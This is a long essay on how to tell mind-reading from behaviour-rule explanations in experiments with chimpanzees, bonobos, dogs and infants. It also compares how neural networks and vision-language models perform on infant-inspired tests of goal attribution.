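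The dispute is then about who has the burden of proof. Another commentator, Irina Mikhalevich, observed that sceptics treat behaviour rules as the default because they consider them simpler, so they see no need to test them first. Halina thinks a rival explanation should have some evidence behind it before experimenters spend time and money controlling for it. This requirement is a sensible protection against rules invented to fit a result, but it does not rule out the line-of-gaze explanation, because separate studies have found that chimpanzees follow the gaze of others to distant objects and can use it to find hidden food.

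### Grapes that look the wrong size

Lurz and the psychologist Carla Krachun designed a test in which following a behaviour rule should lead to different behaviour from attributing a goal. The test concerns what they call internal goals, which are motivational states inside an agent rather than the objects its actions are directed at. They count a perception that leads directly to action, such as seeing food and moving towards it, as a simple state of this kind. When Roche described the design in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, Lurz and Krachun had not yet carried out the test.

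A chimpanzee sits across a table from a human competitor. Two containers sit between them, one with a large grape and the other with a small one. In the practice trials the containers are ordinary, and a competitor who chooses first always reaches for the larger grape. In the critical trials the large grape goes into a container that makes it look small, and the small grape goes into one that makes it look large. The chimpanzee watches the grapes go in, but the competitor arrives afterwards. A bell then signals who chooses first. If the chimpanzee goes first, the experimenters record its choice. If the competitor goes first, they record where the chimpanzee looks in anticipation.

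| What the chimpanzee does | Container it chooses | Container it expects the competitor to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Is fooled by the containers | Magnifying | Magnifying |
| Is not fooled, and expects competitors to take the larger grape | Shrinking | Shrinking |
| Is not fooled, and attributes the misleading appearance to the competitor | Shrinking | Magnifying |
| Is not fooled, and expects competitors to take whatever looks larger to the chimpanzee itself | Shrinking | Magnifying |

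Lurz and Krachun argued that behaviour rules could produce only the patterns in which the two columns match. Roche added the possibility in the last row. In the practice trials, the larger grape also looks larger to the chimpanzee, so the chimpanzee could learn that competitors take whichever grape looks larger from its own position. It would then be noticing how things appear to itself without attributing anything to the competitor.

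Roche admits that a chimpanzee would be more likely to learn about real size in the practice trials, and would have to reinterpret what it had learned once it met the distorting containers. This makes the explanation a little strained, though not impossible. Containers that distorted only on the competitor's side would rule out this explanation, provided that the chimpanzee had once looked in from that side. That design would be much closer to the goggles test, but it would still mainly test whether the chimpanzee understands how the grapes look to the competitor. The practice trials teach the chimpanzee that competitors go for large grapes, and it could treat this as a habit or as a desire.

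### Bonobos and a helpful partner

The food competitions also leave open whether chimpanzees recognise ignorance. A subordinate can do well by avoiding any food the dominant knows about and taking the rest, which requires her to recognise knowledge but not ignorance. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether bonobos recognise ignorance by giving them a partner they would benefit from informing.

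Three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, took part. Each sat across a table from a partner while a second experimenter hid food under one of three cups. The bonobo always saw where the food was hidden and received it if the partner found it. This gave him a reason to point, which apes may need. *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?* describes experiments in which apes showed a person where a tool was when she would use it to get food for them, but did not point reliably when the food was for her.

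A barrier stood between the partner and the cups while the food was being hidden. It had a window in knowledge trials and was opaque in ignorance trials. The experimenters then removed it, and the partner spent ten seconds looking over the cups and asking aloud where the food was, whether or not he knew. Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. The odds of pointing were about 3.4 times as high in ignorance trials, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.5 to 8.3. The bonobos also pointed sooner in ignorance trials, but this partly repeats the first result, because Townrow and Krupenye recorded the maximum response time for any trial without pointing. When the bonobos pointed, they usually chose the right cup. Nyota pointed more with an ignorant partner present than with nobody there.

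Three animals are enough to show that some bonobos adjust their pointing in this way, but too few to show how many do. The study also leaves the logical problem unsolved. Townrow and Krupenye note that the only social cue that differed was the partner's attention to the hiding, which the bonobos could have used to read either minds or behaviour. The rule "point if something blocked his view of the hiding" would produce the same results.

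Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, raised a separate objection, which would apply even if bonobos do attribute knowledge. They imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key lying outside the window. When a stranger walks past, she bangs on the window and points to the key. She has no idea what the stranger knows, but pointing can only improve her chances. A bonobo might likewise point whenever it has no particular expectation about what its partner will do, and stop when it recognises that he knows where the food is.

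Townrow and Krupenye had tried to exclude this possibility by running familiarisation trials before and throughout the test. The bonobos seldom pointed in these trials, and Townrow and Krupenye took this to show that they did not point by default. But the partner saw the hiding in all of these trials, so Royka and Santos would expect little pointing there too.

Royka and Santos want evidence that apes make positive predictions about an ignorant agent, for example that he will look for information. They also ask whether a bonobo would be surprised if an ignorant person found food on the first try when it could be in any of 50 places. Someone guessing at random would do this 2% of the time, so a bonobo that attributed ignorance to the person should be surprised, while one that attributed nothing, and so had no expectation, should not. However, a bonobo could also pass this test by having learned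 that people whose view was blocked rarely find things right away.

In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) agreed that their experiment alone cannot rule out the other interpretation, and they endorsed the tests that Royka and Santos proposed. They still regard the pointing as partial evidence of a positive prediction that the partner is unlikely to find the food unaided. They think this interpretation fits best with other studies in which apes seem to keep track of beliefs.

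Tauzin offered a simpler explanation based on reward. In familiarisation trials, the bonobos learned that they would get the food without pointing if the partner had watched the hiding. Knowledge trials were almost the same, so the bonobos may have simply continued not to point. In ignorance trials, a bonobo that did not point got the food only about a third of the time. Including familiarisation, each bonobo had 144 trials with a partner who knew where the food was and only 24 with one who did not. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the test, but that does not rule out earlier learning, either in familiarisation or from years of requesting food from people.

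An experiment could test this by using an opaque barrier in both conditions and letting the partner look round it in only one. If the bonobos point merely because an opaque barrier makes the trial unfamiliar, they should point equally often in both conditions. If they point less when the partner has looked round the barrier, its appearance cannot explain the difference, but a rule about line of gaze still could.

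Tauzin also had contrary data, from *Context-sensitive adjustment of pointing in great apes* (Tauzin, Bohn and colleagues, 2020), which tested 19 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans with two cups, one behind the other. An experimenter hid a grape under one cup and a less attractive slice of carrot under the other, then left the room. Either the same person or someone who had not seen the hiding then came in, and the ape could point to what it wanted. Pointing straight ahead could seem to mean the front cup, so an ape that wanted the rear one could make itself clearer by pointing from the side. The apes pointed from the side in 13% of trials when the grape was at the back and 4% when it was at the front, but they showed no sign of adjusting their pointing more for the newcomer.

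Tauzin takes this as a sign that only humans adapt their communication to what others know. The 2020 paper more cautiously suggests that apes may represent another's perspective but fail to combine it with the layout of the cups. Pointing from the side was also rare, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The task was also more demanding than the bonobos' task, in which the apes only had to decide whether to point. An ape might recognise that a newcomer has not seen the food but not realise that its usual way of pointing would confuse him.

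## The goggles test: using one's own experience to judge what another can see

In the food competitions and the pointing study, every change in what another agent could see was also a visible change on which a new behaviour rule could be based. In 1998 Heyes proposed a way round this, inspired by a 1975 doctoral thesis by M. S. Novey. The subject would learn about a barrier only by trying to look through it, never by watching anyone else use it.

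*The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) describes the basic design. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims, but it can see through only one pair. Two people then put on the goggles, and the chimpanzee chooses which of them to beg from. The mirrors hide both people's eyes, so a preference for the person who can see would have to come from the chimpanzee's own experience of wearing the goggles.

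Later experiments mostly used two groups. One group finds that a barrier blocks the view, and the other finds that an identical-looking barrier doesn't. Both then watch the same person behave in the same way with the barrier. A rule learned from watching others predicts behaviour from what the other agent does and what surrounds it. In Halina's notation, the situation *s* is the same for both groups, so a rule that leads from *s* to a behaviour *b* gives both the same prediction. If the groups expect different behaviour, the difference must come from their own earlier experience.

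The design is hard to carry out. Heyes lists several requirements: the barriers must look the same from a distance except for a colour cue, the subject must not see anyone react to them beforehand, and the subject must not come to dislike the opaque barrier's colour itself.

### Infants and blindfolds

Meltzoff and Brooks reported the first success in 2008, in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*. Infants of about a year follow an adult's gaze less when her eyes are closed, but they are slower to understand that a blindfold also blocks her view. Meltzoff and Brooks suspected this was because infants often close their own eyes but rarely wear blindfolds.

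In one experiment, 96 twelve-month-olds had different experiences with black cloth. For one group, the experimenter repeatedly raised an opaque cloth between the infant's eyes and a toy. A second group had a cloth with a window cut in it, and a third played with the cloth on a table. All the infants then watched an adult pull an opaque blindfold over her eyes and turn her head towards one of two objects. The infants in the first group, whose own view had been blocked, followed her head turns less than the others did.

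In a second experiment, 18-month-olds who had looked through a trick blindfold, which seemed opaque but was not, followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more than controls did. On a scale from −4 to 4, the infants averaged 1.04 after the trick blindfold and 0.12 after an opaque one. Experience with cloth reduced gaze following in one experiment and increased it in the other, so boredom or wariness of the cloth alone probably doesn't explain the results. But an infant could have learned only that there is nothing to see when an opaque cloth goes up, and so not bothered to look.

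A 2011 study by Atsushi Senju and others required infants to make a more specific prediction. Eighteen-month-olds wore either an opaque blindfold or a trick one they could see through. They then watched a video of an actor who saw a toy hidden and put on a blindfold before the toy was removed. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards the toy's old location, as if expecting the actor to search there.

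### Apes watching a mistaken man

The ape version built on an earlier false-belief test, which lacked the goggles control. *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) showed videos to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The videos featured a man and an ape-like character called King Kong. In one story, Kong hid in one of two haystacks. In the other, he stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes.

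Two introductory videos showed the man searching in the correct place after watching the hiding. In the test video, he left, and Kong or the stone was gone by the time he came back. He then approached or reached towards the middle, without indicating which side he would choose. The researchers called the place where he should have believed the object was the target, and the other place the distractor. Because the object was in neither place, an ape could not succeed by looking at where it actually was. The object also moved from one hiding place to the other, with the man present in one condition and absent in the other, so neither the first hiding place nor the last was the target in both conditions.

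In the haystack story, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either place looked first at the target. If apes had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time (P = 0.098). In the box story, 17 of 22 looked first at the target (P = 0.016). Combining the results for the 29 apes that took part in both stories gave much stronger evidence of a preference for the target (P = 0.001).

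Krupenye and colleagues acknowledged that the apes could have used the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them, but thought the variety of other evidence made this unlikely. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, found their argument intuitive but said it remained a working hypothesis for further experiments to test.

### The same video after different experiences

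Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, added the goggles control. They randomly assigned 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans) to experience either an opaque or a see-through barrier. The two barriers looked identical from further away, but the see-through one used layers of mesh that an ape could see through from close up.

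For about five minutes, an experimenter showed each ape objects and food beside the barrier and then behind it. The next day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same video. In it, the man watched Kong hide an object in one of two boxes, then hurried behind the barrier, with his legs still showing. Kong moved the object to the other box, then took it out and left with it. The man came back and reached towards the middle for six seconds.

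An ape that thought the barrier had blocked his view should have expected him to try the first box, which was the target. If it thought he could see through the barrier, it should have realised that he knew the object was gone, and so had no reason to expect him to choose either box.

The researchers recorded which box each ape looked at first, and also calculated a looking score from the total time it spent looking at each:

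looking score = (target time − distractor time) / (target time + distractor time)

The score runs from −1, for an ape that looked only at the distractor, to 1, for an ape that looked only at the target. An ape that looked at the target for two seconds and the distractor for one would score about 0.33.

| | Opaque barrier (23 apes) | See-through barrier (24 apes) |
|---|---|---|
| Looked first at the target | 7 | 6 |
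| Looked first at the distractor | 6 | 11 |
| Looked at neither box | 10 | 7 |
| Looking score compared with zero | Higher (P = 0.019) | No reliable difference (P = 0.42) |

The groups did not differ reliably in their first looks (P = 0.46), but they did in their looking scores, which favoured the target more in the opaque group (P = 0.033). The looking-score comparison included only 30 apes, because the other 17 had looked at neither box and so had no score.

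### How strong is the ape result?

Kano and colleagues argue that the looking score is the better measure because it uses the whole six seconds, which gives apes more time to form an expectation and reduces the effect of chance glances. They add that it has given more consistent results in studies of people. These are good reasons to prefer it, but the 2016 study based its main result on first looks. In the opaque group, which should have repeated that result, only seven of 13 apes looked at the target first.

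Using two measures also makes a false positive more likely. A common correction is to halve the usual 5% threshold to 2.5%, which the p-value of 0.033 would not meet. The score can also hide large differences in looking time. An ape that glances at the target for a fifth of a second and never looks at the distractor gets the same maximum score as one that stares at the target for all six seconds.

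The see-through group was predicted to show no preference, but apes that had lost interest in the story would also show none. The evidence that apes had an expectation about the man therefore comes from the 13 apes with scores in the opaque group. Three of the 23 apes in that group had seen the same type of false-belief video in 2016. Without those three, 11 apes with scores remained, and their average was still reliably above zero, at 0.52, compared with 0.65 in the earlier study.

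The researchers also changed the barrier partway through the project. Apes at one site were first tested with a black barrier, but it frightened a chimpanzee, and even the see-through version was hard to see through. The researchers sensibly switched to white barriers and analysed only those trials. They found no significant difference between the apes that had encountered the black barrier and those that had not. Still, the experiment needs repeating with more apes and with the looking score chosen in advance as the main measure. For now, it is modest evidence that apes use their own experience to judge what another can see.

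### Distraction, familiar cloth and the experimenter

Heyes had suggested three other explanations for the infant result of 2011, and Kano and colleagues designed their study with these in mind.

One alternative explanation was distraction. Infants who had worn the opaque blindfold might have paid more attention to the actor's blindfold and missed the toy's removal, then looked at its old location because they themselves thought it was still there. Kano and colleagues measured how long the apes looked at the barrier and the boxes during each event, and found no difference between the groups. This makes distraction unlikely, though with so few apes they could have missed a small difference.

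Another problem was that the blindfolds resembled ordinary household cloth, so an infant might have applied something it had learned at home from watching people and cloth. The researchers who tested apes chose materials that the apes did not normally encounter.

Heyes also wondered whether the experimenter had behaved differently while introducing the opaque and the trick blindfolds. In the ape study, the same person at each site performed the same actions with both barriers, matching the path of the object, the hand and the gaze. Pfungst's work with Hans shows that people can give signals without intending to, so it would be safer if the experimenter did not know which barrier was which, but that would be difficult to arrange for someone standing next to it. Any signal would have had to affect how the apes watched a video later, when the barrier was no longer in the room, in a way that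 happened to match the prediction.

### Chimpanzees and dogs in other versions

Karg and colleagues had already tried two versions with chimpanzees. In the first, 25 chimpanzees learned that a face mask was either opaque or see-through, then watched a masked experimenter turn towards one of two toys. The experimenter always wore an opaque mask in the test, so she could not see the toy and give the chimpanzees extra cues. The chimpanzees looked towards the correct side in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. Karg and colleagues suggest that following a gaze takes so little effort that chimpanzees may do it automatically, without considering whether the other can see.

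The second version gave chimpanzees more reason to consider what the experimenter could see. Eighteen of them could steal food from two boxes in front of her, but she pulled the food away if she saw a hand. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a screen lid, which the chimpanzees could see through while it was open. Once it closed, only the experimenter could see through it. The chimpanzees chose the opaque box in about 56% of trials, reliably more than half. They showed no sign of learning this preference during the test, although they lost the food when they chose the screen box.

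Individual chimpanzees varied a good deal, and only ten of the 18 chose the opaque box more than half the time when the alternative was the screen. To check whether the chimpanzees simply liked the opaque box, the experimenter left the room, and their preference disappeared. But the other box in that control had a fully transparent lid. Nobody tested whether the chimpanzees would avoid the screen lid with no one watching, so a dislike of the screen itself could have produced the result.

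Dogs did not pass either kind of test. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) put a transparent screen inside one tunnel and an opaque screen inside another. The dogs could look at the screens beforehand, but in the test they saw only the outsides of the tunnels, which differed in colour. To check first that the dogs remembered which tunnel was which, an experimenter sat out of sight and made chopping noises as if preparing food. In the first experiment, 23 of the 32 dogs went first to the tunnel that would let them watch her.

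The same dogs followed the experimenter's gaze down a tunnel just as readily when its screen blocked her view as when it didn't. In a second experiment, 60 other dogs could steal treats that an experimenter had forbidden. They hesitated longer when she was in the room but did not prefer the treat that the opaque screen hid from her.

The memory check makes forgetting an unlikely explanation for the first result. Lack of motivation is harder to rule out for the second, because a dog that stole in full view suffered no consequences and could usually eat both treats. Lonardo and colleagues suggest repeating the tests with the screens visible. If dogs still ignored what the experimenter could see, the task would be a poor measure of what they understand.

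In earlier studies, dogs took account of whether a person's eyes were open and whether a visible barrier blocked the person's view. If they had been relying on such cues, they would be expected to fail here, as they did. Their failure also suggests that reading human behaviour well is not enough to pass a goggles test, although the dogs' tasks differed too much from the apes' video for a direct comparison.

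### Sorting barriers without attributing sight

The goggles test excludes rules based only on what the other agent does, but Lurz and Perner pointed out that a subject could still use a rule about the barrier. An ape that cannot see an object it knows is behind the cloth could classify the cloth as opaque, like walls and doors. From experience with walls and doors, it might already expect others not to respond to what happens on the far side, so it would expect the man to return to the first box. The ape would have used its own sight to classify the barrier, without considering whether the man could see.

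Kano and colleagues accept that the old rule, that agents search where they last saw a thing, could be revised to say that agents search where they last had an open line of sight to it. The ape would use its own experience to determine which barriers can be seen through.

In a partial reply, Meltzoff and Brooks argued that a subject in such a test learns how a barrier affects perception, which is a psychological fact, and applies this lesson about itself to someone else. But a subject can apply a lesson about itself to others without attributing an experience to them. A person who finds a box too heavy to lift may expect other people to leave it where it is, without imagining how the weight feels to them.

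Heyes accepts that the proposal is coherent, but sees no independent evidence that animals think of opacity in this way. Without such evidence, she argues, the proposal shows only that the data fit more than one theory, which is true throughout science. This may be too dismissive, because chimpanzees in the food competitions already seemed to treat transparent barriers differently from opaque ones. They probably have some way of telling the two apart, whether or not it involves an idea of seeing.

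Mirrors can help separate the two explanations, because a person can see something in a mirror without facing it. Kano and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lurz and others, in which chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors, as evidence against the line-of-sight explanation. The size-distorting containers that Lurz and Krachun proposed could also help, because a chimpanzee could not work out how large the grape inside looks to someone else just by classifying the container as transparent.

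In all these versions, the subject uses its own experience to judge what another can see, not what another wants. Kano's apes had watched the man retrieve the object in two introductory videos, so they could have expected him to go for it again out of habit. The method would be difficult to extend to goals because it depends on the other agent being affected in the same way as the subject. That is safe to assume about looking through cloth, but two agents often want different things, and a subject that judged by its own wishes would then predict the wrong action.

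## Infants watching a hand reach: goal or familiar movement

A test of goals can be simpler than a test of beliefs because nothing has to be hidden. If the agent can see where everything is, its beliefs match reality, and the experimenter can focus on what it seems to want. *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach* (Woodward, 1998) introduced the best-known test of this kind.

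An infant watched an actor reach for one of two toys, say a bear and a ball, placed side by side. The actor took the same toy every time, until the infant got used to the event and looked at it less. An experimenter then swapped the toys' positions. In one test event, the actor reached along a new path and took the same toy as before. In the other, she reached along the old path and took the other toy. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect.

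Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor reached for the new toy, even though her arm followed the familiar path. If they had expected the arm to go where it had gone before, they should have looked longer when it took the new path. Six-month-olds showed the same pattern, and five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker one.

### What the controls exclude

Swapping the toys makes it possible to distinguish a reach for the same object from a reach to the same location. The toys are in the same places in both test events, so the new arrangement alone cannot make one event more interesting than the other.

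Woodward also replaced the arm with an inanimate object of about the same size, which touched the toy. Nine-month-olds did not look longer when the object went to the new toy. Neither did six-month-olds, even when the object had moving digits that grasped the toy. If infants simply noticed which toy something touched, they should have responded to these objects as they did to a hand. Another experiment ruled out the explanation that the hand changed how the toy looked by covering part of it.

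The main remaining alternative explanation is association. An infant who has repeatedly seen a hand with a bear may be surprised to see it with a ball, without any idea that the actor wants the bear. The comparison with an inanimate object only partly addresses this, because infants may watch hands more closely and so learn more about what goes with them. Woodward therefore also tested a different hand action, in which an actor dropped the back of her hand onto a toy. Infants did not respond selectively to a change of toy. In a later review, Woodward argued from such results that neither repeated contact nor attention drawn to the object readily explains the effect.

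In a 2007 experiment by Buresh and Woodward, nine- and 13-month-old infants expected an actor to keep choosing the same toy, but did not expect a different actor to choose it. The infants had therefore not just associated hands in general with that toy, although they could still have associated the toy with one particular person.

A more elaborate rule would fit all these results: if the actor shows signs of being an agent, expect it to go to the same object as before. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) trained a neural network on picture sequences in which people and animals went to the same object after the objects swapped places, while things such as suitcases returned to the same side. They labelled each actor "animate" or "non-animate" but gave the network no information about what the labels meant.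 It reached perfect accuracy with 320 training examples, while a network without the labels reached about 80%. The labelled network could pass both the swap and the inanimate-actor control just by learning which label went with which response.

### One toy or two

In Woodward's experiment, the actor passes over one toy to take the other. Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon tested whether this choice matters. They replaced the hand with a box that moved by itself. Five-month-olds who had seen the box approach one of two objects looked longer when it later approached the other. Infants who had seen it approach the only object present did not look longer when a second object was added and the box approached it.

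This is evidence against a simple association, since the box and its object had appeared together in both conditions. Luo and Baillargeon concluded that infants need to see an agent choose before they can attribute a preference to it. But *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (2012) reports that older infants expect an agent to keep pursuing its old goal when a new option appears, even if they have never seen the agent choose. An association would produce the same expectation, so the single-object control does not consistently distinguish association from goal attribution.

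Showing only one object does help with a different ambiguity. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that an actor who takes the bear may want the bear or may be avoiding the ball, and that researchers usually assume the actor wants the bear. When only one object is present, the actor can't be avoiding another one.

### A jump with nothing to jump over

In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others took a different approach, described in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021). Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle repeatedly jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across.

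Infants looked longer at the jump. An association between the two circles can't explain this, because the small circle reached the large one in both events. Familiarity with the movement can't explain it either, because the jump was the familiar movement. The experimenters also showed some infants a circle that jumped from the beginning with nothing in its way. Those infants had no clear expectation at the test, so a general preference for watching jumps is an unlikely explanation.

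Gergely and Csibra think that infants relate an action to its outcome and to the obstacles in the way, and expect the agent to reach the outcome efficiently. In their view, this counts as attributing a goal, even if the infant has no idea of desires or beliefs. A sceptic could describe the same expectation as a rule about behaviour, that things take the shortest open path to where they usually end up. That rule is much broader than "the circle jumps", and it extends to new arrangements of obstacles.

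The two methods test different parts of goal attribution. The jumping circle has only one destination, so that test cannot show whether infants know which of two objects an agent is after. Woodward's test shows that infants expect an agent to reach for a particular object, but not that they can predict how the agent will get it. Infants do not seem to need practice at an action to interpret it. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) reports goal attribution in infants who cannot yet reach for objects.

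### Apes, a hand and a mechanical claw

In *Great Apes Generate Goal-Based Action Predictions*, Kano and Call (2014) adapted the reaching test for 22 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes watched films of a human hand grasping one of two objects. After the objects swapped places, the hand reached only partway, between them, while an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked. They looked ahead to the object the hand had grasped before, not to that object's old location. When a mechanical claw performed the same actions, they made no prediction.

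Because the hand stopped in the middle, its direction did not show which object it would reach for. The claw has the same weakness as Woodward's inanimate objects, since the apes had presumably seen far more hands than claws. They did not expect the claw to return to its old location either, so they may not have formed any expectation about it. A learned association between the hand and the object would also produce the same glances as attributing a goal to the hand.

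The ape experiment also used a different measure from Woodward's. It tracked where the apes looked in anticipation, which reflects a prediction, while Woodward measured how long infants looked at an event after it happened, which reflects surprise. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* (2012) found that the two measures gave different results in nine-month-olds, whose looking times depended on the identity of the object but whose anticipatory glances did not. The ape result and Woodward's therefore may not be the same finding in two species.

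### Infants and neural networks watch the same videos

Gandhi and colleagues turned these experiments into a test for machines, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. Its short animations show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight introductory videos, followed by two possible endings, one expected and one unexpected. In the episodes based on Woodward's test, a shape repeatedly goes to the same object out of two, and then the objects swap places.

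The first networks tested learned to predict either the shape's next movement or the next video frame. Gandhi and colleagues used a network's largest prediction error during an ending as the measure of surprise. The score was the percentage of pairs in which the unexpected ending produced the larger error, so guessing would give 50%. The benchmark included 28,000 training episodes, but their arrangements differed from those in the test.

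On the swap task, one network scored 26%. This is more informative than a score near 50%, because it means the network usually predicted that the shape would return to the old location. Two others scored about 48%. In about 70% of trials, they predicted that the shape would go to the nearer object. This is the same nearer-target rule that the robot watcher could learn, and here actual training produced it.

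The networks did much better at predicting efficient paths, scoring above 90% when a barrier moved or disappeared. But two of them made little distinction between shapes that had moved efficiently before and shapes that had taken pointless detours. The same two networks' success at a task with a key was also misleading, because they had apparently learned to expect the shape to go straight to the object. They scored 99% and 100% when there was no barrier, 78% and 77% when a barrier was present but didn't block the object, and only 57% and 63% when the shape needed the key to remove a barrier.

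In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. Parents closed their eyes so that they would not unintentionally cue their infants, and the person recording where the infant looked did not know which video was playing.

The infants looked longer when the shape went to a new object after the swap, first in a sample of 24 (P = 0.040) and then in one of 48 (P = 0.049). They also looked longer when a shape that had moved efficiently later took an unnecessary detour (P = 0.016 and P = 0.008). They showed no reliable difference on the other four tasks, which the researchers used only in the second experiment. These included tests of whether infants attached a preference to one particular shape and whether they understood the key.

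Stojnić and colleagues suggest reasons for these failures. In the task with two agents, the new shape appeared only in the expected ending, where its novelty could have held the infants' attention. The key was unlike any tool the infants had used. Both explanations are plausible but untested. The researchers also concluded that infants, unlike the networks, expect even a previously inefficient agent to become efficient in a new setting. The evidence for this is weak because infants did not look reliably longer at the inefficient ending in that task (P = 0.119), and the conclusion relies on finding no detectable difference between that task and the one with an efficient agent.

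The swap task therefore shows the clearest contrast between infants and networks, where the infant effect was small but appeared twice. The overall comparison reflects less well on the benchmark. Stojnić and colleagues measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' across all six tasks, and the distances ranged from 0.297 to 0.492. A hypothetical model that was never surprised by anything came closer to the infants, at 0.143.

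### Later models on the benchmark

*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold) tested a video transformer, a network that compares many frames of a video with one another. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) later introduced IRENE, which receives each frame as a list of objects with their positions, colours and shapes. The percentages below come from the second paper's comparison.

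| Task | First three networks | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps to its object after the swap | 26–48 | 81 | 49 |
| Preference belongs to one agent | 48–50 | 49 | 75 |
| Only an efficient agent is expected to stay efficient | 50–74 | 34 | 86 |
| Key needed to remove a barrier | 47–63 | 64 | 84 |
| No barrier, so no need for the key | 99–100 | 98 | 78 |

Neither newer model does well on every task. The video transformer passes the swap task but does not connect the preference to a particular agent. IRENE appears to make that connection but fails the swap task, which is odd because connecting a preference to an agent should require representing the preference in the first place. In the swap task, the objects stay in roughly the same places until the swap, whereas in the two-agent task they move around. IRENE may track objects only when it cannot rely on a simpler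 pattern in their locations.

Researchers have also tested a model with goals built into it. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes the program, which infers an agent's preferences and efficiency from its actions. Bortoletto and colleagues left it out of their comparison because the program judged plausibility using classifiers trained on artificial data similar to the test episodes.

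Surprise scores need careful interpretation even when they match predictions. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), a paper on physical events, warns that a score for a whole video may reflect differences elsewhere in the scene. On the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, the largest error could likewise come from a frame unrelated to the agent's choice. Researchers could check this by recording when and where the error occurs.

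The tests now also cover more kinds of scenes and models. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* uses scenes with several agents. Treger and Ullman gave a version of Woodward's original test to general-purpose models that can interpret images and video.

### Vision-language models and a ball that someone else moves

Treger and Ullman showed 200 adults one video each. In half the videos, a girl, a dog or another animate actor moved to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum struck something inanimate, such as a ball, which rolled to one side. The two objects then swapped places, and participants chose between a picture of the actor or ball beside the same object and a picture of it in the same place. Eight vision-language models, some released in 2026, answered the same questions without special training.

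Treger and Ullman report accuracy for each type of actor. The columns below instead show how often a model chose the *same object* for each type, which makes it easier to see what the model is doing. A model that always chose the same object would score 100% in both columns, and one that always chose the same place would score zero in both.

| | Same object, animate actor | Same object, inanimate actor | Difference |
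|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% | 56 points |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 |

The first four models clearly treated the two kinds of actor differently. The last four showed no sign of doing so, since with 100 trials of each kind, a difference of up to about 14 points either way could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 still usually predicted that even animate actors would return to the same place, although its 94% accuracy on inanimate actors was the highest of any model.

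Qwen 3.5 Plus separated the two kinds of actor more sharply than the adults did. But the pendulum appeared only in the inanimate videos, so a model could have used it as a cue to predict a return to the same place. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of Woodward's experiment. A useful control would put an idle pendulum beside the girl and let the ball start moving by itself, like Luo and Baillargeon's box. A model that relied on the pendulum would then predict that the girl would return to her old place and the ball would follow its object.

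## Infant false-belief tests and their replications

In the reaching experiments, the actor always knew where the toys were. Predicting what a mistaken person will do is harder, and for years psychologists thought it was beyond children under about four, who usually fail the Sally-Anne test.

In 1994, an experiment by Wendy Clements and Josef Perner suggested that younger children might understand more than they say. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) describes the story used in the experiment. A mouse named Sam had a home with two exits and a box in front of each. He did not know that his cheese had been moved from one box to the other. When young three-year-olds heard that Sam was coming for his cheese, most looked at the exit by the box that had first held it. When the experimenters asked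 where he would come out, the same children named the exit by the box that now held the cheese. Later researchers dropped the question and relied on looking alone, which let them test much younger children.

### A toy that moves while the actor is away

*Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) combined the Sally-Anne story with the looking-time method Woodward had used. In the study, 56 infants watched an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box, next to a yellow one, and later reach into the green box again. The toy then stayed where it was or moved, with or without the actor watching. Finally, the actor reached into one of the boxes, and the experimenters measured how long each infant looked.

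| What happened before the final reach | Where the actor should think the toy is | Where the toy is | Reach that infants looked at longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toy stayed in the green box | Green | Green | Yellow |
| The actor watched it move to yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| It moved to yellow unseen | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| The actor watched it move to yellow, then it moved back unseen | Yellow | Green | Green |

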